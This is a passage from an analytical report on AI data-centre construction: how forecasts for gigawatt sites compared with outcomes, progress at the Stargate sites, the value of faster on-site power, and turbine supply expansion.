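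**Prometheus** missed its forecast by the most. On Epoch AI's current schedule, it will pass a gigawatt of facility power in July 2027, 14 months later than the forecast of May 2026, or in April 2027 if its overheads are slightly higher than the default assumption. The gas plants are the main cause. In June and September 2025, Ohio approved the two plants that supply the first tents, and Cleanview gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for both. If that was already the target in November 2025, most of the campus would have had to run without them to reach a gigawatt by May. Epoch AI also changed what it counts. According to its *Changelog*, in April 2026 it removed five ordinary data centres and a tent that did not serve AI, which cut the projected compute by about a sixth. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) still reported a forecast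 of more than 1,360 megawatts by the end of the year.

**Abilene** probably passed a gigawatt in November, four months late. Crusoe, the developer, finished the first two buildings in about a year, but the next two fell behind. Their permits gave March 2026 as the completion date, and they looked complete in satellite images from that month, but they were not running in late April. Epoch AI estimates that they started in late May, while Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, says they were still not online in June. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI, with a total of 618 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.87 gigawatts of facility power. No company has confirmed a later figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings started running on 1 November, assuming that they took seven months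 from the same visible stage, as Building 3 had.

The cause of the delay is less clear at Abilene than at Prometheus. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that during the first winter the Abilene site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Those outages affected buildings that were already open, and may or may not have delayed the next ones. They show that capacity can be installed and powered but still unable to run work every day.

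The forecasts were better in other respects. The five sites Epoch AI named are still the five largest on its list, and their total capacity came closer to the forecast than most of the individual dates did. The forecast implied a total of at least 5 gigawatts by the end of July 2026, with at least one gigawatt at each site. The sites had about 4.2 gigawatts then and passed 5 around the start of November. By the end of November the total was about 5.7 gigawatts, because Colossus 2 had grown well beyond one gigawatt and made up for the two sites that fell short.

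### How much the record can prove

Some of these capacities are estimated rather than observed, because Epoch AI's database adds a building on the date its analysts have estimated for it, unless new evidence arrives first. New Carlisle's rise to 1,037 megawatts on 19 October is based on a rule of thumb, since the latest detailed satellite image of the site dates from June. The figure of 676 megawatts for Prometheus is based on the assumption that both gas plants were fully running by 30 November, while the last direct evidence, from August, supports 471 megawatts.

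That August evidence is unusually good because two independent signs of activity agreed. An infrared drone video showed heat rising from four of the six tents next to one gas plant, and it showed that turbines making up about 69 per cent of the plant's capacity were running. A finished exterior is weaker evidence that a building is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted four buildings at Abilene as running. Five days later, Epoch AI reduced the count to two after Oracle mentioned that 200 megawatts were operational.

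Company statements vary just as much. In September, Oracle gave the number of buildings, the megawatts and who had received them, and its figure matched the power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. In January, Musk announced a round number for a site that didn't have the cooling to support it.

Even estimates of past capacity can change between versions of the data. A June 2026 version of Epoch AI's figures put Prometheus at the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in late May, but the October version gives 419,000 for the same month. Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Fairwater Atlanta would be just above a gigawatt if its true value were at the top of that range, and New Carlisle would be below a gigawatt if its true value were near the bottom. A forecaster scoring old predictions should therefore save each version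 of the data and record which capacities a company or an independent measurement has confirmed.

Five sites are too few for a precise correction, but every forecast was too early. Counting from the forecast date, the sites that reached a gigawatt took between 1.4 and just over 2 times as long as Epoch AI had expected. Part of the error may come from how Epoch AI chose the sites. It listed those it estimated would exceed a gigawatt in 2026, so sites whose size or speed it had overestimated were more likely to be included.

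The range for the invented site easily covers a delay of four months, the median of the five, but not one of 14 months, because the nine-in-ten date is only about ten months after the even-chance date. Moving the nine-in-ten date from November 2030 to spring 2031 would be sensible even without a specific threat such as a state pause.

### Progress at the Stargate sites

Abilene is the first of seven American sites in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey put the sites' combined planned capacity at more than 9 gigawatts of facility power. Abilene, now probably complete, accounts for about an eighth of that. None of the other six sites was running in April.

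| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Construction began | Projected completion | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026, now November | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, the rest estimated |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | Roof going onto first building, April 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Still under construction, November 2026 |
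| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | No power online, July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Foundations, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Foundations, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

The next capacity should come from Shackelford or Milam. Vantage, the developer at Shackelford, promised to hand over the first building there in late 2026. Epoch AI adds six months for installation and commissioning to the construction dates in the site's state filings, so a December handover would mean computing starts in about June 2027. Filings for Milam gave a date of October 2026 for the first building there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects 857 megawatts of IT power for the finished site.

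The end of 2028 looks achievable on construction time alone. Abilene took about 29 months from land clearing to its estimated completion, and the five remaining large sites have roughly 33 to 39 months, although most are bigger. Power is a greater risk. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have carried gas to the Doña Ana site. Cleanview reports that environmental groups are also asking federal regulators to allow more time for comment, and that the site could be years late if the groups succeed. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still put completion in the last quarter of 2028.

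The five large sites also share causes of delay. All would serve OpenAI, Oracle would own the chips at four, and Vantage is building two. Their combined 8.1 gigawatts are projected for the same quarter, so a financing problem at OpenAI or Oracle could push several gigawatts into 2029 or later at once. If each site independently had an even chance of finishing by the end of 2028, the expected total would be about 4 gigawatts and the chance of getting all 8.1 would be 3 per cent. Shared causes make it more likely that all the sites finish by then, and also that almost none do.

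Planned capacity can move between companies even after construction starts. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but it withdrew and Microsoft took the adjacent site. The expansion may still add to the world's compute, but a forecaster has to move it from OpenAI's total to Microsoft's. In August 2026, OpenAI leased another campus, of 10 gigawatts, from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This campus is larger than the seven sites combined, and a forecaster will need dates for each phase's chips, buildings and power before adding that phase to delivered capacity.

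## Deciding whether to pay for earlier power

A developer facing a long wait for a grid connection can often get power sooner from another source. That power usually costs more, and whether it is worth buying depends on what the site would earn in the months it gains.

### Adding lost compute to the cost of energy

Energy analysts usually compare power sources by levelised cost. They add up the cost of building and running a plant over its life, discount later years, and divide by the electricity delivered, discounted in the same way. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, by Alex Newkirk and colleagues, adds the rent that the chips could have earned while the site waited for power:

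lost compute in a year = idle hours × number of GPUs × rent per GPU-hour

speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(capital + running costs + lost compute) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [energy delivered ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

Both sums run over the years t of the project. The discount rate r is 7 per cent, and the extra half year places each year's costs and energy at the middle of that year. The rent is $2.40 per GPU-hour, the market price of Nvidia's H100 in May 2025.

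If 100,000 GPUs wait a year for power, the lost compute is worth 100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 per GPU-hour, or $2.1 billion. A site of this size needs up to about 131 megawatts, so the loss is about $16 billion per gigawatt. These figures do not subtract operating costs or the hours when no customer would have rented the chips.

Newkirk and colleagues compare four ways to power such a site: the grid, a gas plant with diesel backup, and two systems that use solar panels and batteries. Panels, batteries and chips all run on direct current (DC), so a system that stays on DC throughout avoids the equipment and losses of converting to alternating current (AC) and back.

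| Power source | Time to power | Share of US locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| AC solar and batteries | 2 years | 0% | 0% |
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | about 0% | 35.2% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years, by region | about 15% | 9.2% |

Grid power generally has a lower energy cost than DC solar, but DC solar is the better choice overall because it is ready sooner. The grid is still better where electricity is cheap and connections are quick, as in East Texas and Georgia, or where sunshine is poor and the connection queue is short, as in Maine.

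The 85 per cent is a share of land rather than of likely sites. The model divides the continental United States into 4,317 equal tiles and gives a tile of Nevada desert the same weight as one in Northern Virginia.

The model's gas timings also match few actual purchases. A large turbine ordered from GE Vernova at the end of 2026 would probably start supplying power in 2032 or 2033, well over four years later. Small turbines can be running in one or two years, and the model doesn't include a case where gas is as fast as solar or faster.

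The two-year estimate for solar assumes that developers can acquire land without delay. One of the paper's designs, for 50,000 GPUs in southern California, needs 447 megawatts of panels to serve a peak load of 65 megawatts, because the panels must also charge batteries for nights and cloudy spells. At the paper's 4.17 acres per megawatt, that is about 1,900 acres. A one-gigawatt site of the same design would need about 45 square miles, roughly twice the area of Manhattan, though land adds little to the cost. The estimate also assumes a mature supply of DC equipment, some of which manufacturers do not yet sell commercially.

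### What one year is worth in West Texas

In West Texas, DC solar for 100,000 GPUs costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. The paper puts industrial grid power in Texas at about 5.5 cents, with a three-year wait, so solar provides power a year sooner.

Over the life of the site, solar costs about $2.0 billion more than the grid in present value. The year of compute it gains is worth $2.1 billion when it occurs, or $1.8 billion discounted to the start of the project. The grid is therefore the better choice by about $0.2 billion, and the two options break even at a rent of about $2.70 per GPU-hour.

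The speed-adjusted formula ranks them the other way, at about 70 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar and 73 for the grid. It includes the cost of lost compute in the first two years for both options, although neither could have opened by then, and the grid option spreads that cost over one year less of electricity. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that the starting date affects the ratio but expect it to matter little, yet it decides the result when the options are this close. A developer should instead compare total dollars and count lost compute only from the earliest date the site could open.

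Solar is clearly worth its extra cost if a grid connection takes four years instead of three. It then gains two years of compute, worth $3.4 billion in present value, for about $2.1 billion in extra energy costs.

This comparison assumes that a developer who chooses solar relies on it for 25 years, but many developers want expensive power only until they can connect to the grid. The site uses roughly 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, so even at a dollar per kilowatt-hour, a year of temporary power would cost about $0.9 billion, less than half of the $2.1 billion in rent.

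### When a delay costs less

The $2.1 billion estimate is based on the chips earning nothing during the delay. But the rent comes from a market in which other owners are running the same chips, so an owner with access to a powered hall elsewhere could run the delayed chips there. The full loss applies only when such halls are scarce.

If customers would rent the chips for 80 per cent of the hours, and leaving the site idle saves $0.2 billion a year in operating costs, the loss from a year's delay falls to $1.5 billion. If the chips also spend nine of the twelve months at another site, the loss falls to about $0.4 billion plus the cost of moving them.

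The chips' delivery date matters just as much. If solar is ready in month 24, the chips arrive in month 30 and the grid connects in month 36, solar gives the developer six extra months of compute instead of twelve. A developer should therefore value earlier power by how much sooner it lets the site open.

A developer who has not yet bought the chips can postpone the purchase and keep the money for another year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models this case for a 100-megawatt data centre that would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A one-year delay would cost about $550 million, less than three months' revenue.

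This is because the model delays the whole project by a year, including most of the spending. The project is worth about $10 billion. At the model's discount rate of around 6 per cent, receiving that value a year later costs $10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06), or $566 million, which is almost the whole effect.

| | *Speed-to-Power* | *The Compute Coalition* |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the delayed year | The site loses it for good | The site operates a year longer at the end |
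| When the developer buys the chips | The delay does not change it | Later, if the site opens later |
| Cost of a one-year delay, per gigawatt | $16 billion | $5.5 billion |

Neither treatment is right for every site. The lower figure assumes that a year of operation at the end of the project is as profitable as one now, which is doubtful if today's rents reflect a temporary shortage. It also leaves out the advantage an AI company gains by training a better model before its rivals. The higher figure counts a year's rent as lost and includes no credit for chips the developer has not yet paid for, so it suits chips already in a warehouse or due on a fixed date under contract.

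The lower figure also depends on a high rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume $10 an hour for a GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The related B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises the project's value by 8.5 per cent. If the same ratio holds when revenue falls, a one-third drop would cut the project's value by more than half and reduce the cost of a year's delay to roughly $240 million.

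### Rents that move while a site waits

The H100's rent has been volatile. 정 reported that it rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. In the West Texas example, solar and the grid almost exactly break even at $2.74, while solar comes out about $0.6 billion ahead at $3.53. The transaction price is safer to use, since some advertised chips may never rent at the advertised price.

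In late November Sing Tao Daily reported that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60 per cent in a year, and that tighter credit might be one reason. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers and falling rents in recent weeks. Both reports can be true, because rents can fall for a few weeks and still be higher than a year earlier.

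The decision depends on the rent two or more years from now, when only one of the two power sources would be running. Newkirk and colleagues assume it stays at $2.40. At the median location, DC solar beats the grid as long as the rent stays above $1.61. If H100 rents fell by 18 per cent a year from $2.40, they would reach that level after two years, just as the solar plant opened.

Older chips may keep their value better than that. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that they remain useful for running open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate. Ornn runs a market for computing power, so it stands to benefit if people believe that old chips last. Also, a site that opens in 2029 will probably contain newer chips that do more work per watt, so a megawatt may hold its value even if the H100 loses value.

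### What buyers have used instead of the grid

Many developers have decided that speed is worth the price. Developers of about 30 per cent of planned American data centres expect to use on-site power, according to a Cleanview analysis cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power brings first operation a year sooner, in 18 months rather than the 30 needed with the grid. The averages in Epoch AI's data were also a year apart, at 13 and 25 months, but the researchers lengthened both because queues have grown and the data may favour fast projects.

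**Gas turbines** are the most common choice. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive. Small ones arrive sooner, but the smaller ones are less efficient. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, gas plants of 10 to 20 megawatts deliver power at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while large combined-cycle plants, which reuse their exhaust heat, come close to the price of grid power. The turbine's price matters less. Doubling it adds $168 million to the cost of the 100-megawatt site in *The Compute Coalition*, under a third of the cost of a year's delay.

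**Reciprocating engines** burn fuel in cylinders, like a ship's engine. Cleanview reported that Vantage ordered more than 670 of them, totaling 2.58 gigawatts, for the Stargate site in Shackelford County. With many small units, one failure matters less, but engines need air permits too. Nebius and its development partner secured 400 megawatts of engines for their New Jersey site, then repeatedly ran into obstacles getting a "minor" pollution permit. A "major" permit would take years.

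**Fuel cells** produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit less than turbines, and developers can often install them sooner, but their high cost has limited their use. Developers of the Stargate site in New Mexico plan to use 2.45 gigawatts of them. Their manufacturer, Bloom, generally supplied sites of a few megawatts before the AI boom. The fuel cells also depend on the gas pipeline that the state has blocked.

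**Batteries** need solar panels, wind turbines or the grid to charge them. Meta's site in Mesa, Arizona, draws on 300 megawatts of nearby solar farms and batteries, and Google is building a cluster in Minnesota alongside 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and storage. Waiting for permits can take up much of the time saved. A solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the main bottleneck for such projects because they cover so much land.

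### Accepting cuts at peak times

A flexible connection lets a site use the grid before the utility has finished every upgrade. In return, the operator agrees to draw less power when the network is full. To do so, the operator can run the site on batteries for a few hours, postpone computing work or move it to another region.

Power cuts can cost much less than a long wait. Stopping 100,000 GPUs for 1 per cent of the year, or 88 hours, loses $21 million in rent at $2.40 per GPU-hour. If this happens every year for 25 years, the loss has a present value of about $250 million, an eighth of the rent lost in a full year without power. Cuts in 10 per cent of hours would cost about $2.5 billion over the same period, more than a year's delay. If the cuts end when the utility completes its upgrades, far more frequent cuts could still cost less than waiting.

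Before signing, a developer should ask for a limit on the hours of power cuts per year and a date after which the cuts will stop. The length of the longest single cut also matters, because four-hour batteries will not last through a three-day heatwave. Cuts are less disruptive for training, which can pause and resume, than for chatbots, whose users expect an immediate answer.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres reduced their demand just 1 per cent of the time, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The time an individual site would save is harder to estimate. The Texas grid connects new power plants in two to three years by letting them start before all the network upgrades are complete, compared with five to seven years elsewhere in the country. That is encouraging,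 but data centres may not see the same savings because they add demand rather than supply.

A site that runs on its own power can also accept some interruptions. For DC solar, raising availability from 90 to 99 per cent adds about 20 cents of compute value per kilowatt-hour, which exceeds the cost in every climate zone that Newkirk and colleagues tested except Seattle's. Raising it to 99.9 per cent was not worth the cost in any zone on compute value alone.

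### Memphis and Abilene

xAI, now part of SpaceX, bought speed with temporary turbines. The grid could not supply its Colossus 2 site in Memphis soon enough, so the company installed portable gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 there were 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits.

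Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in about 15.5 months. Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt per year, so a one-gigawatt site can earn $0.8 billion to $1 billion a month.

The speed-adjusted cost excludes the harm caused by the turbines, much of which falls on people living nearby. Residents told Gaffney that a constant drone keeps children awake despite a $7 million sound wall. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that each year the plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

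xAI itself bears the legal risk. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company, alleging that it had built and operated 27 turbines without the required permits or the best available pollution controls. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case on 19 October. xAI's own request for dismissal also failed, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. If it ordered the turbines to stop and xAI had no other power, the company would lose up to $1 billion in revenue from a one-month shutdown.

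Crusoe, the developer of Stargate's Abilene site, got Texas's approval for a 360-megawatt gas plant six days after applying. It then bought aeroderivative turbines instead of waiting up to seven years for combined-cycle ones. The first two buildings were running within a year, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured.

Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the permanent gas plants. That is about $8 billion to $10 billion more than a typical building with power but no chips, which costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. If a year's delay costs $16 billion per gigawatt, Crusoe would recover the extra money by opening the whole site six to eight months sooner. If a year's delay costs $5.5 billion, it would have to open 18 to 22 months sooner. The cost of speed alone is lower than these figures imply, because some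 of the extra money bought a plant that will supply electricity for many years.

Abilene probably didn't gain even six months overall, because its later buildings fell behind. Amazon began building New Carlisle, which uses grid power, at about the same time as Abilene. Amazon finished the first 500 megawatts there in June 2025, about three months before Abilene's first two buildings opened, and the site passed a gigawatt about eight months before Abilene probably did. A developer who can get a grid connection that quickly should take it. Others should pay for on-site power only if the buildings and chips will be ready to use it.

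## Predicting whether suppliers will expand

A developer can pay more to move up a queue, but only new factories and power plants shorten the queue for everyone. A forecast for 2028 can rely on expansions already under way, while one for 2031 also depends on decisions that equipment makers and power companies have not yet made.

### Why a maker with a full order book may hold back

A factory has to earn back its cost over decades, but even a five-year order backlog guarantees work for only a fraction of that time. If demand then falls, the owner recovers little of what it spent, because few other businesses want a plant built to make turbine parts. Suppliers can therefore benefit from waiting to see whether demand lasts before they expand.

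Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and is equally likely to be worth $1.8 billion, if the boom lasts, or $0.4 billion, if it does not. A supplier that builds now gains $0.1 billion on average. A supplier that waits a year to see whether the boom lasts, and builds only if it does, gains $0.8 billion half the time, or $0.4 billion on average. Even if the delay reduces that gain by a tenth, waiting is worth more than three times as much as building now. Waiting is worth less if a rival would take the customers in the meantime.

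A new factory also lowers the price of the products a supplier makes in its older factories. *AI for AI*, by Alexander Crosier, Kyle Onghai and Ronnie Sircar, analyzes this effect for power plants.

### An investor who chooses how hard to build

The model has one investor, who owns every power plant in a market resembling Texas. Demand starts at 63 gigawatts, including 8 for data centres, and electricity initially costs $30 per megawatt-hour. Traditional demand grows by 3 per cent a year before any response to prices. New data centres arrive at random, about 26 a year at an average of 225 megawatts each, which adds about 6 gigawatts a year. The price moves until demand equals supply. Traditional customers stop buying altogether at $70 and data centres at $150.

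The investor chooses λ, the average number of plants completed per year, and pays

C(λ) = λ^β/β + ρλ

The exponent β is greater than 1, so the cost is convex. The second term adds a fixed amount ρ for each expected completion. In the simplest version, β is 2, ρ is zero and each plant has 100 megawatts of capacity. The formula gives the cost in thousands of dollars per hour, so completing an average of ten plants a year costs $438 million a year, and completing 20 costs $1.75 billion.

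The investor maximises expected revenue minus this cost over six years, discounted at 3 per cent a year. Let Δv be the amount by which one more plant would raise the value of everything the investor owns. The best pace is

λ* = (Δv − ρ)^(1/(β − 1)) if Δv is greater than ρ, and zero otherwise

The investor builds faster until the added cost of building one more plant a year equals what a plant is worth to the investor. If a plant is worth less than ρ, the investor builds nothing. With β at 2 and ρ at zero, the investor completes an average of ten plants a year if each is worth $88 million, and 20 if each is worth twice as much. A higher β makes the pace less responsive to a plant's value.

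Crosier and colleagues took the demand figures from Texas and the usual pace of plant completions from 2015–2025 records, but the costs are illustrative. In a version with six technologies, the investor builds all of them when power is very scarce. As supply grows, the investor stops building large nuclear and coal plants first, and keeps building gas, solar, wind and small reactors until supply meets demand.

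The price rises from $30 to between $46 and $49 over six years, even though the investor builds at the pace that suits it best. If plants are added at their historical pace, the average price after six years is only $33. With average demand growth and no new plants, the paper's demand curves imply a price of about $50. By the same calculation, a price of $46 to $49 corresponds to only 3 to 9 gigawatts of new plants in six years, compared with about 35 gigawatts at the historical pace.

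### Why investment can stop while demand grows

The investor builds so little because each new plant reduces the income from the others. At the start, another 100 megawatts earns $3,000 an hour at $30 per megawatt-hour. But selling that extra power lowers the price by about 6.6 cents on all 63 gigawatts, which costs the investor $4,200 an hour. Adding the plant would therefore reduce the investor's total income even if construction were free.

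Growing demand can reverse this. If data centres push the price to $50 while capacity stays at 63 gigawatts, another 100 megawatts earns $5,000 an hour and reduces the other plants' earnings by only about $2,800. The investor builds only when a new plant earns more than the others lose, so it builds in this case. Doing so lowers the price and shrinks the gain from the next plant. In the simulations, the pace of construction falls towards zero while data centres keep arriving.

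The paper also gives an extreme case in which the investor never builds, however fast demand grows, because each extra gigawatt of capacity cuts the investor's total revenue by 63 per cent. This case is a mathematical illustration rather than a plausible power market.

Some of the slowdown comes from the model's six-year horizon. A plant finished in year five earns only one year of revenue in the model, although a real one would run for decades, so the model understates how much an investor would build, especially towards the end. It also leaves out fuel costs and retirements.

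Real power companies have been slow to respond as well. The grid operator PJM raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, mainly because of data centres. Crosier and colleagues report that its July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new capacity. Slow permits and turbine shortages could explain that even if power companies weren't worried about lower prices.

### Many firms instead of one

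Crosier and colleagues leave competition to future work, but their figures are enough to calculate its first effect. A company that owns 1 per cent of the plants bears only $42 of the $4,200 loss and gains the whole $3,000, so it will build wherever the expected price covers the cost of the plant. A company with a quarter of the market still gains about $1,950 an hour before building costs. Competition therefore produces more capacity and lower prices than a single owner would choose.

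It may also reduce the cost of building quickly. Under the model's cost formula, ten firms that each complete one plant a year pay a tenth as much in total as one firm that completes ten. This holds if the cost comes from stretching each firm's staff. If it comes from a shortage of turbines, dividing the work saves nothing, because all the firms face the same queue.

Competing suppliers may also overbuild. Each may plan around today's high price without knowing how many rivals are doing the same, and the price falls only after the new plants open.

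The single-investor model probably fits turbine makers better than Texas power companies. Texas has many plant owners, while Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) describes GE Vernova as one of three global manufacturers. A maker with a third of the market bears a third of the revenue lost when turbine prices fall, which gives it a strong reason to limit expansion. However, its signed contracts usually protect the price of turbines it has already sold, so a new factory would mainly lower the price of later sales.

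### What makers planned in 2026

Makers of turbines, transformers and chip packaging are all expanding, but they prefer methods that commit them to little.

GE Vernova plans to add 10 gigawatts of annual turbine output and is getting the first 4 from two existing factories, according to its *2025 Investor Update*. Half of the 4 will come from Belfort in France, which can make more of an older 90-megawatt turbine without new capital spending. The rest will come from Greenville in South Carolina, through about 400 new machines and a labour contract that allows normal weekend shifts. Most of the machines will be in place by the end of 2026, but the company does not expect to reach its full 24 gigawatts a year until 2028, because its own suppliers also have to produce more. In *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production*, the US Department of Energy also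 asked about sub-suppliers, materials and workers, any of which could hold back a manufacturer that is willing to expand.

At the same investor event, GE Vernova added $1 billion to its planned capital spending for 2025 to 2028, most of it for grid equipment, and $4 billion to its share buybacks, so it evidently had money for more factories. Strazik, the chief executive, suggested that the company would not decide on further turbine capacity for at least 18 months. Yet by the autumn of 2026 it was planning for 30 gigawatts a year, so a forecaster should not treat a maker's current plan as its limit.

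Siemens Energy is spending $1 billion to restart turbine manufacturing in North Carolina and expand factories in four other states (Plautz, 2026, *Siemens Energy to spend $1B expanding US turbine and grid factories*). Restarting an old plant should be quicker and less risky than building a new one.

Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, estimates that announced plans could raise the industry's annual turbine capacity by roughly 30 per cent by 2030. This looks low, since GE Vernova plans a 50 per cent increase and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity. Luckow may be using a later baseline or leaving out less certain plans. A range of 30 to 50 per cent allows for both possibilities.

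A supplier is more willing to expand if its customers share the risk. Nvidia does this for chip packaging by prepaying. GE Vernova has been asking the largest cloud companies to commit to minimum purchases for 2031 to 2035, and in December 2025 it expected at least two to sign within a year. Signed commitments would be good evidence that more turbine capacity is coming.

For memory makers, converting existing lines is easier to reverse than building a new plant. Strazik said that rivals can enter the grid equipment market much more easily than the gas turbine market, so a grid equipment maker that limits its own expansion may do little to keep prices up.

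### The last turbine boom

The previous boom in gas turbine orders came in the early 2000s, when developers rushed to build gas plants that would sell electricity at market prices instead of to captive customers. It ended as power prices fell and lenders withdrew. American orders for large turbines reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, a level last seen in that boom, but averaged less than 10 gigawatts a year over the past two decades, according to Luckow. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) says overcapacity dominated the gas turbine market for most of the past decade. If a manufacturer had built enough factories to meet peak demand, most of them could have sat idle for 20 years.

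Luckow forecasts another, smaller fall, with new gas-fired capacity worldwide peaking at 96 gigawatts in 2030 and then settling at around 60 gigawatts a year. A factory that opens in 2030 would therefore start production just as the market shrank by more than a third.

Expansion is less risky for GE Vernova than for a company that only makes new turbines, because GE Vernova also services them. A turbine needs its first major overhaul four or five years after delivery, and the overhaul uses parts from the same supply chain as new turbines. GE Vernova expects servicing to absorb some of its added capacity by the mid-2030s, so its output of new turbines could fall even if demand doesn't collapse.

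### How a long wait inflates orders

When waits lengthen, buyers have to order further ahead, which is sensible for each of them. *Integrating Upstream Supply Chains into Generation Expansion Planning* (Yao, Bernstein and Dvorkin, 2025) modelled Maryland's power system and found that supply-chain limits led a cost-minimising planner to invest earlier in options with short lead times. Martucci reported that by July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031.

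Early ordering can produce a boom and a bust even if buyers' needs don't change. Suppose buyers need 50 gigawatts of turbines a year, factories make 50, and the wait is one year. Buyers then have 50 gigawatts on order. Over three years, a scare about shortages convinces them that they must order four years ahead. They place an extra 150 gigawatts of orders, which lengthens the queue and makes their worry seem justified. Manufacturers respond by raising capacity 30 per cent.

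| Years | Need (GW per year) | Orders (GW per year) | Factory capacity (GW per year) | On order at end (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scare | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1–3 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 4–6 | 50 | 0 | 65 | 50 |
| From year 7 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

Once the new factories open, buyers can again get a turbine within a year. They already have four years' supply on order, so they order nothing for three years. Almost a quarter of the factories' capacity is idle, even though buyers' needs have not changed.

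Duplicate orders make the bust worse. As with requests for grid connections, a buyer may reserve turbines from two makers and keep whichever arrives first. If the 200 gigawatts in the example came with another 40 gigawatts of duplicates, canceling the duplicates would remove almost ten months of expected work about when the new factories opened.

GE Vernova's order book could also have grown because customers ordered earlier, without needing more turbines. Turbines under contract rose from 55 gigawatts in June 2025 to 122 in September 2026, or from 2.8 years of work to 6.1 at 20 gigawatts a year. Customers who needed a steady 20 gigawatts a year would have caused the whole increase if they had begun ordering 3.3 years further ahead. Any growth in a queue can be described this way, so the calculation doesn't show that this happened, but a forecaster cannot infer growing need from growing orders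 alone.

### Signs of a lasting shortage

Reservations that become firm orders on schedule are strong evidence of real projects. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global. If the pool of reservations stayed the same size, a quarter to a half of them would convert each quarter. GE Vernova's customers converted 18 per cent of theirs in the second quarter of 2026. Many of those reservations were new, so the lower rate is not alarming, but it would become so if it kept falling as the reservations aged.

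Buyers who accept a less familiar product to get it sooner probably need it, since a developer that only wanted a place in line would have little reason to do so. Modern Power Systems reports that Ansaldo Energia, an Italian maker returning to the American market for new plants after more than three decades, has sold eight turbines for a Texas data-centre project, with deliveries from 2027. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) links the return to the same surge in demand that is driving the three large makers to expand.

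Prices for capacity already in use are harder to inflate than orders. Reserving a turbine for 2031 adds nothing to today's demand for electricity or computing, so high GPU rents and power prices point to a present shortage, though it may not last until new factories open. If customers begin reselling turbine slots for less than the makers charge, the queue probably overstates demand.

Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* reports that new contracts fell from 20 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 to about 11 gigawatts in the third. Buyers may have finished bringing their orders forward, or GE Vernova may have had fewer slots left to sell before 2031.

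### The case for each view of the present boom

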